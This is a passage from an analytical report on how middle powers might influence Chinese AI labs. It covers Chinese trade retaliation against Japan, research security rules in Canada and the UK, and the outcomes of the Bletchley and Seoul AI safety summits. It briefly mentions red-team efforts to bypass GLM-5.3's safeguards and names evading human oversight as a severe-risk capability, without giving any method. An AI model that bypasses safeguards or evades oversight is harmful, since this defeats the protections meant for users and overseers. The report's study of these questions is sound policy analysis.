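- It stopped sales of molybdenum powder and some forms of tungsten, and sold Japan none of some gallium products between January and April.
- Exports of germanium and graphite did not change much, and Japan could still buy light rare earths, which China does not control.

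The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) suggests that China chose measures that would hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

Japan's yttrium imports fell by 74% in the first half of 2026, and its imports of dysprosium raw material fell by 82%, according to Japanese figures in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). Companies got by on stocks and scrap for months. But by October, Japan had only a few months' supply of yttrium left and had asked Washington to intercede with Beijing, according to *FT* (Наумова, 2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting.

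There is no reliable figure yet for the total cost. When the January ban began, the Nomura Research Institute estimated that a year of rare earth restrictions would cost Japan $17 billion in lost production (The New York Times, *China’s Threat to Block Rare Earths Has Put Japan on High Alert*). That is about 0.4% of Japan's GDP. The actual loss could be smaller because China did not stop every shipment. Still, by July, company filings showed that the shortage was beginning to affect the wider economy (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026, *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*).

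The travel advice did much less damage. Far fewer Chinese tourists came, but total visitor numbers from January to October fell by only 2.5%, to 34.6 million (Ganglani 2026, *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship*). Tourists from other countries made up for most of the drop, but Japan could not replace Chinese dysprosium as easily.

By December 2026 the dispute had lasted more than a year. Takaichi and Xi shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen in November but held no talks. When asked there whether Japan would intervene over Taiwan, Takaichi declined to answer and said Japan's position had not changed since 1972, according to Reuters' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). She had not retracted her remarks but was choosing her words more carefully.

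### Three earlier disputes

South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system. China stopped group tours to South Korea. Citing fire safety, Chinese inspectors also closed dozens of supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, the Korean company that had provided land for the system. The Hyundai Research Institute estimated in 2017 that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won that year, or about 0.5% of GDP. South Korea kept the system but said in October 2017 that it was not considering hosting more and would not join an American missile defence network.

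Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in April 2020. China then put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and blocked Australian coal. According to the Australian Treasury, sales of the affected goods to China fell by A$5.4 billion over the year to June 2021, but sales of those goods to other countries rose by A$4.4 billion. Winemakers lost much more of their trade than miners did. Australia kept its main policies, and China had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024.

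In November 2021, Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" instead of "Taipei", the name most countries insist on. Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods, and China pressed multinational companies to drop their Lithuanian suppliers. The pressure on multinationals was the greater threat, because China had bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports. Lithuania did not rename the office, although its president said within two months that the name had been a mistake.

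These governments mostly refused to reverse their decisions. South Korea's promise about future missile systems was a more useful concession to China, and it suggests that retaliation may work better at deterring further measures than at undoing existing ones.

### Has China punished anyone over AI?

In February 2025, after several governments restricted DeepSeek's app, the Chinese foreign ministry accused them of turning trade and technology into political issues. It also said China never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. There is no public evidence that China punished Italy, South Korea, Taiwan or Australia economically for the restrictions.

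When China restricted gallium and germanium exports in 2023, it was probably warning all the governments involved in the equipment controls rather than punishing the Netherlands. It announced in July that exporters of the two metals would need licences, three days after the Dutch government published its first rule on immersion machines. The timing looks like retaliation, but the requirement applied to every country, and the United States had begun the campaign for equipment controls. China resumed exports once it had issued licences.

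China also made threats in private. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. But when China cut off minerals in 2026, it cited Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, not the equipment controls Japan had introduced in 2023.

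One explanation is that China weighs the harm a government has done to it against what it would lose by retaliating. An app ban does China little harm, especially when the lab gives its chatbot away. Equipment controls do a lot of harm, but Chinese chipmakers still buy machines, parts and repairs from ASML and Tokyo Electron and could lose them in a larger dispute. In the Nexperia case, a Chinese owner had lost control of a valuable company, and China could block most of the company's shipments with one order. Beijing seems willing to take greater risks over Taiwan, since it retaliated against Japan despite needing Japanese equipment.

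| Government action | China's response |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek restrictions, 2025 | Protests |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls, from 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium worldwide, private threats to Japan |
| Dutch order at Nexperia, 2025 | Export block on the company's Chinese sites |
| Japanese remarks about Taiwan, 2025 | Export bans, blacklists, travel advice and a seafood ban |

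China's reactions to bans on Huawei, its largest maker of telecoms equipment, fit this explanation less well. After Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, the Swedish company Ericsson's share of a major Chinese 5G tender fell from about 11% to 2%. China could easily do without Ericsson because Huawei makes similar equipment. But the UK also excluded Huawei that year, and China did little beyond warning of consequences. In November 2020, the Chinese embassy in Australia circulated a list of 14 complaints that included the country's exclusion of Huawei more than two years earlier. China may still hold a technology restriction against a government later, even if the restriction seems to go unpunished at first.

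Either of two other factors could explain why China held back over the DeepSeek restrictions, even if it never considered what the app was worth. The restrictions came just after Donald Trump returned to office, when he was threatening tariffs on allies as well as on China, so Beijing had reason to be friendly towards Europe, Japan and South Korea. It would also have had to punish many governments at once.

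If the explanation is roughly right, a government that asks a lab for a privacy policy or a published safety test can expect little more than complaints. The risk of retaliation would be greater if it ordered cloud companies to drop every Chinese model, or if several large countries closed their markets just before Moonshot tried to list its shares. These measures are also the most likely to make a lab change its plans.

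The MATCH Act could also make retaliation over equipment more likely. If ASML could no longer supply China, Beijing would have less to lose by punishing the Netherlands. Any servicing that Washington still allowed would give Beijing some reason to hold back.

### Does the threat make governments back down?

The Dutch suspension of the Nexperia order is the clearest sign that retaliation can stop a measure. The signs are weaker for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments keep some of their restrictions secret. Japan also had not copied the American limits on particular Chinese buyers by late 2024, which would be consistent with the threats Bloomberg described. But Japanese toolmakers wanted to keep their Chinese customers, so Japan had a reason to hold back even without threats.

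The cases we can observe may make deterrence look weaker than it is. A minister who drops a plan because a carmaker is worried about losing its supply of rare earths will rarely announce it. The governments that China has publicly punished are those that went ahead anyway, so they are probably harder to deter than average.

Retaliation can also push governments to depend less on China. After China cut off rare earth exports to Japan during a dispute over islands in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and improved its recycling. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%, but Japan still depended almost wholly on China for some heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium. These were among the metals that China withheld in 2026.

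Japan is now trying again to diversify its mineral supplies, with more partners. It has joined a G7 pledge to rely on no single country for more than 60% of its rare earths by 2030. Mitsubishi Materials already gets about 70% of its tungsten feedstock from recycling and aims for 100% by 2030. In October 2026 Takaichi and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to cooperate on critical minerals, according to Japan Today's *Japan, Germany leaders target closer ties on critical minerals*.

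Governments can back down in the short term while diversifying for the long term. The chairman of Sumitomo Electric, a large tungsten buyer, said in June that Japan would need to talk to the Chinese government if the restrictions continued, and he was also expanding the use of recycled metal. Until its mines and recycling plants are ready, a government in this position has good reason to avoid new disputes, and pressure on a Chinese AI lab would be easy to postpone.

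### Could allies retaliate together or share supplies?

The European Union has a law for such disputes, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, while China was pressuring Lithuania, and it came into force two years later. If the EU finds that another country is using trade or investment to force it or a member state to change policy, it can impose tariffs, restrict services or exclude that country's companies from public contracts. The EU could, for example, restrict Alibaba's cloud business in Europe, though it would do so to end the coercion, not to make Alibaba's Qwen models safer.

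The procedure is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 countries representing 65% of the EU's population. The EU must also try to negotiate before it retaliates. It could move faster, but at the normal pace it would need about six months, and the Dutch order on Nexperia lasted seven weeks. The EU did not use the law in that dispute.

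The law may do more good as a threat. If Chinese officials expected Germany and France to join in a response, they might hesitate to single out the Netherlands. But the countries with the most trade to lose would have to agree to help, and Japan, South Korea and Australia are outside the EU.

Stockpiles could help much sooner if governments fill them before a crisis. In June 2026 Takaichi planned to propose a joint G7 stockpile of critical minerals, according to Global Times' *Takaichi seeks G7 framework to counter China's export curbs* (2026).

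Japan's yttrium imports show what a stockpile would cost. They came to 204 tonnes in the first half of 2026 after falling by 74%, so a year earlier they were about

204 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 785 tonnes.

The shortfall was therefore about 580 tonnes in six months, or 1,160 tonnes a year. In October 2026, yttrium sold for about $9 a kilogram inside China and at least $1,150 outside. A stockpile to cover a year's shortfall would cost around $10 million at the Chinese price and $1.3 billion at the price abroad, so Japan would have saved a great deal by buying early. The prices may be for a different form of yttrium from the one Japan imports, but the difference is so large that this would hardly affect the conclusion.

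Sharing a stockpile is harder than filling one, because under China's January ban, anyone in another country who passes restricted Chinese goods to Japan in breach of the rules will be legally accountable. If a German company released Chinese yttrium to a Japanese firm with military customers, China could punish the German company too. The safest joint stockpile would therefore hold metal from Australia or recycling plants, which is scarcer and more expensive.

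## Do research security rules affect Chinese frontier labs?

A middle power can withhold knowledge as well as machines and chips. Research security rules screen or bar research partnerships, grants and visas that could give a foreign military or state access to sensitive knowledge. Canada, the UK and Japan have such rules, and the Netherlands plans to start screening researchers.

Research security rules probably have little direct effect on labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which can hire people trained at Chinese universities and read foreign research online. But the rules can hinder foreign scientists who want to work with Chinese colleagues on AI safety.

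### Who the rules cover

Canada has the clearest rule. For funding rounds launched since 1 May 2024, federal agencies refuse a university grant that would advance a sensitive technology if anyone on the project works for, or gets support from, an organisation on a government list. Of the 103 organisations on that list, ISED's *Named Research Organizations* (2024), 85 are Chinese and the rest are Iranian or Russian, although the official text of the rule, ISED's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023), calls Canada's approach "country-agnostic". Many of the Chinese organisations are military or police academies, but the list also includes large universities such as Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

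The UK screens people instead of projects. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, a Chinese citizen usually needs a certificate from the Foreign Office before starting postgraduate study or a research job in a sensitive subject. Citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore, are exempt, according to the Foreign Office's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*.

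The British scheme originally covered weapons of mass destruction, and the government extended it to advanced conventional military technology in October 2020 (HM Government, 2021). Officials also refuse applications that contain false or unverifiable information. A refused applicant must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same course at the same university, but can apply elsewhere at once. Researchers who come to work under a Global Talent visa, which is meant for leaders in their field, need no certificate, so the scheme affects students more than established AI scientists.

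Japan relies on export controls. Its trade ministry lists foreign organisations it suspects of involvement in weapons of mass destruction, and a Japanese university may need a licence to share technology with them. Beihang is on that list too, according to *Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics*, a profile compiled from several governments' lists. Since May 2022, Japan has also required licences to share controlled technology with some people inside the country who are under strong foreign influence.

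The Dutch government has been preparing a law to screen researchers before they can work with the most sensitive knowledge. Dutch universities also have guidelines, updated in 2026, for balancing openness with protection against foreign interference, according to the University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update July 6-10 2026* (2026).

### How often do governments refuse?

| Scheme | Period | Applications | Refused | Share |
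|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK vetting of students and researchers | 2022 | 50,000 | 1,104 | 2.2% |
| Canadian research partnerships | July 2021 – March 2023 | 1,739 | 32 | 1.8% |
| Canadian research partnerships | April 2023 – March 2024 | 1,140 | 4 | 0.4% |

The Canadian figures come from the government's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* and count only refusals on security grounds. They cover older guidelines that apply to some grants with a private-sector partner. A Canadian professor who wanted to work with Alibaba or DeepSeek could come under these guidelines, since neither company is on the list of named organisations. The government promised the first results of the newer policy for late 2025, but ISED's index of annual reports stops at 2023–24.

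British refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 951 in 2021, according to Technology Times' *Scientists, students entry to UK refused amid China crackdown* (2023). The scheme began to cover employed researchers as well as students in 2021, which must explain part of the jump. Applications also grew, from 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, according to a minister's statement to parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The 2025 figure is well below the 50,000 reported for 2022, so either demand has fallen since or the two sources use different counting methods.

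The British government does not publish decisions by country, as it said in a written answer on Parallel Parliament. A rough calculation still gives an idea of the scale. The refusals in 2022 included 839 students. If half of them were Chinese and a tenth of those wanted to study AI, the UK turned away

839 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 42 people

who might later have joined a Chinese lab. That is a tiny number beside the AI graduates that China's own universities produce every year. Some of the 42 probably studied in another country instead, and others may have stayed in China, where a lab could hire them sooner.

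Refusal figures undercount the partnerships the rules prevent, because they leave out professors who drop a Chinese partner before applying. The fall in Canadian refusals from 32 to 4 could mean applicants had learned to manage risks or had stopped proposing risky partnerships. There is some evidence for both. The share of applicants who correctly identified the risks of their projects rose from 47% to 65%. The University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update Oct 6-Oct 10*, which summarises a 2025 conference, reports that some researchers, particularly those early in their careers, avoid foreign collaborations and student hires because they misunderstand the rules.

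### One application under the Canadian rules

Suppose a professor in Montreal wants a federal grant to make chatbots harder to trick into giving dangerous instructions, and her co-applicant would be a colleague at Beihang University who has worked on the same problem.

Roy first has to decide whether the project aims to advance a sensitive technology. It does, because Roy hopes to find a new training method, and ISED's *Sensitive Technology Research Areas* includes machine learning and natural language processing, with no exception for safety work. The University of Waterloo's *Sensitive Technology List (STL)* shows that a newer government list also names generative AI, but grant applicants still use the older one, according to the University of Victoria.

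Everyone with a named role must then declare that they have no current tie to a listed organisation. The colleague would have to leave either Beihang or the project. A Beihang professor is unlikely to resign for a Canadian grant, so Roy applies alone.

Roy also wants to hire a doctoral student whose first degree is from Beihang. The policy allows this because it doesn't cover past ties. But if the student still receives a scholarship from Beihang, they have to give it up before joining. Students without a named role don't sign the declaration, but they must follow the same rule throughout the grant.

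According to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, Roy and the Beihang colleague could still write a paper together on a separate project without affecting Roy's eligibility, because officials assess each grant on its own and do not treat co-authorship as an affiliation. If they published the grant-funded research together, however, Roy could breach the policy. The agencies check a random sample of funded projects, and a serious breach can lead to repayment of the money or a ban on future grants.

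Either of two changes would make the original partnership acceptable under this policy. Roy could choose a colleague at Tsinghua or Peking University, since neither is on the list. Or the original partners could give existing chatbots a standard set of questions and compare the answers, because the policy does not cover research that only uses a technology. If they invented a better test, they might have begun to advance machine learning and would have to tell the funding agency.

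### Do the labs need these ties?

Most founders of China's frontier labs did not come from the universities that Canada restricts. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua, Z.ai grew out of a Tsinghua research group, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng studied at Zhejiang University. Canada lists neither university. Some of the labs' engineers surely studied at Beihang or Harbin, which Canada does list, but a Canadian grant rule does not stop a Chinese company from hiring them.

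DeepSeek's staff also seem to have needed little foreign training. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, so fewer than half could have been at a British or Canadian university. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

The study covers only DeepSeek at the start of 2025, so it is a limited guide to Chinese labs in late 2026. DeepSeek may have hired more people with foreign experience since then, and other labs could depend more on people who trained abroad. Even a few such people can matter a great deal if one of them founds a company, as Yang did. But a government could hardly have known which student would do that when deciding on a visa.

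Machine learning researchers usually publish their methods online, so a DeepSeek engineer can read a paper from Toronto on the day it appears. Research security rules can limit access to unpublished results, equipment and the practical knowledge people gain from working together, but these matter less to a company that already trains some of the world's best models than to a university group new to the field.

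The United States has gone much further. From 1 October 2026, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, bars its grant holders from working with organisations on American restricted lists. Science magazine reported that this would rule out almost all collaboration with Chinese scientists on the foundation's projects (cited in University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update July 13-17 2026*, 2026). In July the Pentagon also added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two leading universities that Canada does not list, to its own research blacklist (University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update July 20-24 2026*, 2026).

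If Canada copied these lists, it would cut off more of the universities where frontier labs recruit. But the labs could still recruit there, and the students would still have Chinese professors and computers.

### Have joint papers declined?

From 2010 to 2021, the UK and China produced more joint AI publications than any other pair of countries except the United States and China, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023. The figures end just as the UK was widening its vetting, so they don't measure the wider scheme's effect.

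A later fall in collaboration with foreign researchers would not by itself prove much about the rules' effect. The pandemic stopped visits at about the same time, and China has since tightened its own controls on researchers' travel. Some Chinese scientists may also have found good partners at home and lost interest in foreign ones.

Canada's list allows a better test because it restricts some Chinese universities and not others. Suppose the number of AI papers Canadian researchers wrote with listed universities fell from 100 in 2023 to 60 in 2027, a drop of 40%, while the number they wrote with unlisted ones fell from 200 to 160, a drop of 20%. The pandemic and Chinese travel rules should affect both groups roughly equally, so the extra 20 percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of the policy's effect.

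This estimate could be too high if researchers replaced a partner at Beihang with one at Tsinghua. The effect would also take years to appear, because the policy does not apply to existing grants and papers often come out long after the research. Even a large drop in collaboration with universities would not show that a lab such as Moonshot had missed anything as a result.

### What the rules protect

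These rules are mainly meant to keep military technology from China's armed forces, and the case for them is stronger on those grounds. The United States put Harbin Institute of Technology on its Entity List in June 2020 because the institute had sought American technology for Chinese missile programmes, according to ASPI, an Australian think tank. The institute also runs several defence laboratories. A Canadian taxpayer might reasonably object to paying for joint robotics research there, whether or not it helped Chinese frontier labs.

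Civilian universities can have military ties too. ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker* classes Peking University as civilian but rates its risk as "high", compared with "very high" for Harbin. Canada has chosen to restrict Harbin but not Peking, which leaves some risk but keeps much of Chinese science open to Canadian researchers. Canadian universities welcomed the published lists because they made clear which partners to avoid, according to University Affairs' *Universities welcome clarity on national security rules*.

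Supporters also point out that a mistake is permanent. The British minister Seema Malhotra told parliament that sensitive knowledge "cannot be recovered" once shared. This is a good reason to be careful with an unpublished weapons design, but a weaker reason to restrict a machine learning method that its inventors will soon post online.

### What they cost

Delays are the best-documented drawback of research security rules. The British government says it decides about 98% of applications within 30 working days. At 35,000 applications a year, the other 2% would be about 700. The MP Wendy Chamberlain described waits of up to six months. She said that some researchers had gone to other countries instead, and that companies had pulled out of university projects because they could not wait. In Canada, University of Calgary staff looked into 852 organisations in a single year, according to the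 university's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report*.

The rules may also discourage people who pose no risk. Canadian officials worried about a "chill" in ethnic communities while drafting the policy, according to FIPA's *Ottawa worried about chill in ethnic communities over research security memos*. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity* found no drop in the number or diversity of grant applicants, but it evaluated the older partnership guidelines over a period that ended before the named-organisations policy took effect.

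The charge of discrimination is harder for the UK to answer than for Canada. Canada screens researchers by where they currently work, so a Chinese citizen employed only in Toronto passes as easily as a Canadian. The UK calls its scheme country-agnostic, but who must apply depends partly on citizenship, so an American and a Chinese student on the same course face different rules.

The rules can block AI safety work that both sides would want, because neither Canada's policy nor the British guidance exempts safety research. Roy's project might have produced a method that Beihang's researchers passed on to a Chinese lab, which could then have released a safer chatbot. Under the Canadian policy, officials don't weigh that benefit against the risk, since a current tie to Beihang is enough to rule the project out.

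A general exemption would be hard to write. To make a chatbot resist tricks, researchers usually have to invent better tricks, which a military hacker could also use. Governments could more easily exempt particular kinds of work, such as shared tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and let officials review the results before publication.

Even without an exemption, Canada's policy allows more safety work than the new American rules do. A Canadian professor can still apply for a federal grant to work with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, one of the best-known Chinese scientists to warn about the risks of AI. Scientists can also meet at privately funded dialogues, which the grant rules do not cover. But a young professor who has heard that working with Chinese partners can cause problems may never learn that such a project is allowed.

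## What followed from inviting China to the Bletchley summit?

While Western governments were making it harder for universities to work with Chinese partners, Britain invited the Chinese government to the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain had almost nothing to offer Beijing except a place at the summit, so the invitation was an attempt at persuasion.

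The summits that began at Bletchley led two Chinese frontier labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, to promise in writing not to release models whose risks they could not control. Z.ai has since become more careful with its most dangerous model, but there is little evidence that it did so because of the promise.

### The invitation

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation because she believed Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. The dispute came at a tense time in the UK's relations with China (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). A week before the summit, the deputy prime minister said China had accepted but the government would wait and see whether Chinese officials came.

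China attended the summit. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on its behalf and offered to help build an international "governance framework", according to South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). The official attendance list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, and two companies, Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba was the only one of today's six Chinese frontier labs on the list.

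China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that the developers of these models have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. But the declaration sets no deadlines and requires no particular test. It also allows for differences in how countries regulate AI, so China could sign it without changing any of its rules.

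A smaller group of governments reached a separate understanding with leading companies about testing models before release. China was not part of it.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

At the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further and agreed to work out when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk. The Independent's examples of such abilities are helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. Chinese officials attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Only ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration, and China was not among them, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

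The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the statement included too little on national security and how global governance would work in practice. Around the same time, Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which was again voluntary and emphasized spreading AI's benefits more.

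China has signed the broad statements but not the Seoul agreement on severe risks, which is the most relevant to how a lab releases a model.

Beijing has also promoted its own forums. Two weeks before Bletchley, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which says all countries should have equal rights to develop AI and opposes technological barriers between them. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. A meeting on these terms would probably focus more on Dutch and Japanese export controls on chipmaking equipment than on Chinese labs' safety tests.

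### What Z.ai promised

Sixteen companies, including Z.ai (then called Zhipu), agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in the announcement that developing more general AI brought a responsibility to make it safe. The Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

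None of the three appears on the official lists of participants at Bletchley or Seoul. Tencent attended both summits and Alibaba attended the first, but the American evaluation group METR lists neither as a signatory. A summit invitation was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a Chinese company to sign.

In the central promise of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company agrees to set a threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold, and keep the risks below it. If a company can't keep the risks below the threshold, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. For example, a lab might decide not to publish the weights of any model that could break into a hospital's computers unaided, unless the model had a safeguard that users could not remove.

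The companies had to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit. The table compares Z.ai's promises with its record up to the autumn of 2026.

| Promise | Z.ai's record |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Had published none by June 2026 |
| Set and explain thresholds for intolerable risk | Gave none in its August 2026 account of its safety work |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the threshold | Held back GLM-5.3's weights at first, but without a public threshold to judge the decision by |
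| Test models for severe threats, internally and externally | Reported no independent testing in spring 2026, then outside assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| Explain how outsiders help assess risks | Described their role in general terms |

The evidence for the spring comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades AI companies. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire. It said it had no official safety framework and had not commissioned an independent organisation to test its best model for dangerous capabilities before release. It also said it had an internal plan for keeping more general AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and many solutions were still uncertain.

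Z.ai reported that it had rehearsed an emergency and tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and that more than ten technical staff worked on product safety. It also said it had a written policy of telling a regulator if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute could not verify these answers. If the written policy exists, Z.ai must have some idea of where the limit lies, but outsiders cannot check whether the limit is sensible or whether a model has crossed it.

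### A more careful release

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the company first gave it only to trusted partners. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

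Z.ai's interim results, published that month, describe the precautions in more detail. Chinese security teams tried to get around the model's safeguards, and Z.ai used these attempts to strengthen the safeguards. It also invited professional teams to independently assess how well the model performed high-risk tasks. Only verified security researchers and institutions would get access to the model's most sensitive capabilities.

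This is much closer to the Seoul commitments than what Z.ai reported in the spring. The company says outsiders, not Z.ai, judge the balance between releasing a capability and limiting its risks. But it does not say what finding would have led the outsiders to advise against release, or whether Z.ai would have had to follow that advice.

Z.ai also worked with security researchers to find flaws in other people's software. They found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security company Qi An Xin among the partners. Z.ai keeps a public ledger of the flaws that software makers have fixed. For the others, it publishes only a hash, a code that lets Z.ai prove later what it had found without revealing the flaw now.

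The ledger lets outsiders check some of Z.ai's claims about how capable the model is, and the repairs make software safer. But the ledger does not show that the model itself is safe, because a model that finds a thousand serious flaws for defenders could find others for criminals.

Restricting access also stops working once Z.ai publishes the weights. By the end of September, Z.ai had released the model more widely, after a delay of less than seven weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found the model's safeguards easy to bypass. If Z.ai had published a threshold beforehand, outsiders could now judge whether the release broke its promise.

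### Did the summits make the difference?

Z.ai's new precautions came 27 months after it signed the commitments in Seoul and 18 months after the deadline for its framework. If the commitments had prompted these precautions, Z.ai would probably have started with the framework, which takes little work to write. Instead, it did some of the harder work and did not produce a framework.

The model's capabilities better explain the timing. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of similar hacking capabilities, and gave it first to organisations that could use it to fix software. Z.ai did something similar four months later with a model it was advertising as a rival. It could have copied Anthropic's approach without knowing about the Seoul commitments.

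Z.ai also had commercial reasons. It was starting to sell cybersecurity services, and it said in its interim results that business customers rely on outside confirmation when deciding whether to build a model into their systems. A bank is unlikely to let a model search its code for weaknesses if it doesn't trust the developer.

Pressure may have come from inside China as well. In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance issued its own AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business among the first signatories. The signatories promised to research the risks of advanced AI and share their findings. Z.ai reports the flaws it finds to China's national vulnerability databases, so Chinese officials have a direct interest in this work.

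The Seoul commitments may have influenced the domestic ones, which appeared seven months later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Britain and South Korea used the Seoul commitments to seek a global consensus on best practice by approaching developers directly. If the Chinese alliance borrowed from the Seoul commitments, the summit could have influenced labs that never signed anything abroad. To show that it did, we would need drafts of the Chinese text or testimony from the people who wrote it.

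Comparing labs gives little evidence that signing mattered. Moonshot is not on METR's list of signatories, yet in October 2026 it deliberately limited the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax signed but had published no framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The commitments seem to have worked better outside China. By December 2025, 20 companies had signed and 12 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 were among the 17 non-Chinese signatories, and none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Three companies is a very small sample, though, and some non-Chinese signatories, such as France's Mistral, had not published one either. Several of the companies that did publish, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had begun working on such policies before Seoul.

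Even the companies that kept this promise have become less strict. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Z.ai would have had more reason to publish a firm threshold if its American competitors had kept their pledges.

Signing gave outsiders a commitment to hold Z.ai to. The institute can ask where Z.ai's framework is, and the company has to admit that it doesn't have one. But the institute's reviewers also raised Z.ai's grade slightly for signing, so the company got some credit for a promise it had not kept.

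### Was it a mistake to invite China?

Supporters of the invitation can point to the contacts it created. Chinese officials, scientists and companies discussed catastrophic risks with their Western counterparts, and the Chinese government signed a statement that such risks exist. When China later set up an association to deal with foreign safety institutes, those institutes already knew some of the people involved. Such contacts would be useful to a government that needs to warn Beijing about a dangerous model, even if they have not yet affected any model's release.

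These contacts might have existed without the summit. Chinese and Western scientists were already holding their own talks on AI risk in the autumn of 2023, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva the following May. Bletchley's particular contribution was to bring ministers, scientists and companies together.

Critics can correctly reply that China gained standing as a responsible AI power and gave up nothing for it. It signed a non-binding declaration, declined in Seoul to help define severe risks, and faced no consequences when Z.ai missed its deadline. But the value of that standing is hard to judge. Xi had announced his own governance initiative before the summit, so China did not need a British invitation to present itself as a leader. The invitation also did not stop other countries from putting pressure on China. The Netherlands, for example, extended its equipment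 controls ten months after Bletchley.

The invitation therefore looks like an easy step that did little to make Chinese models safer. Excluding China would have saved Sunak an argument with his own party, but there is no reason to think it would have made Z.ai more careful.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain plans to try again in 2027, when it will chair the G20. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

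China is a member of the G20, so Burnham does not have to decide whether to invite it. But because the G20 works by consensus, China and the United States would both have to accept the text. The easiest way to get their agreement would be to make it as general as the Bletchley Declaration.

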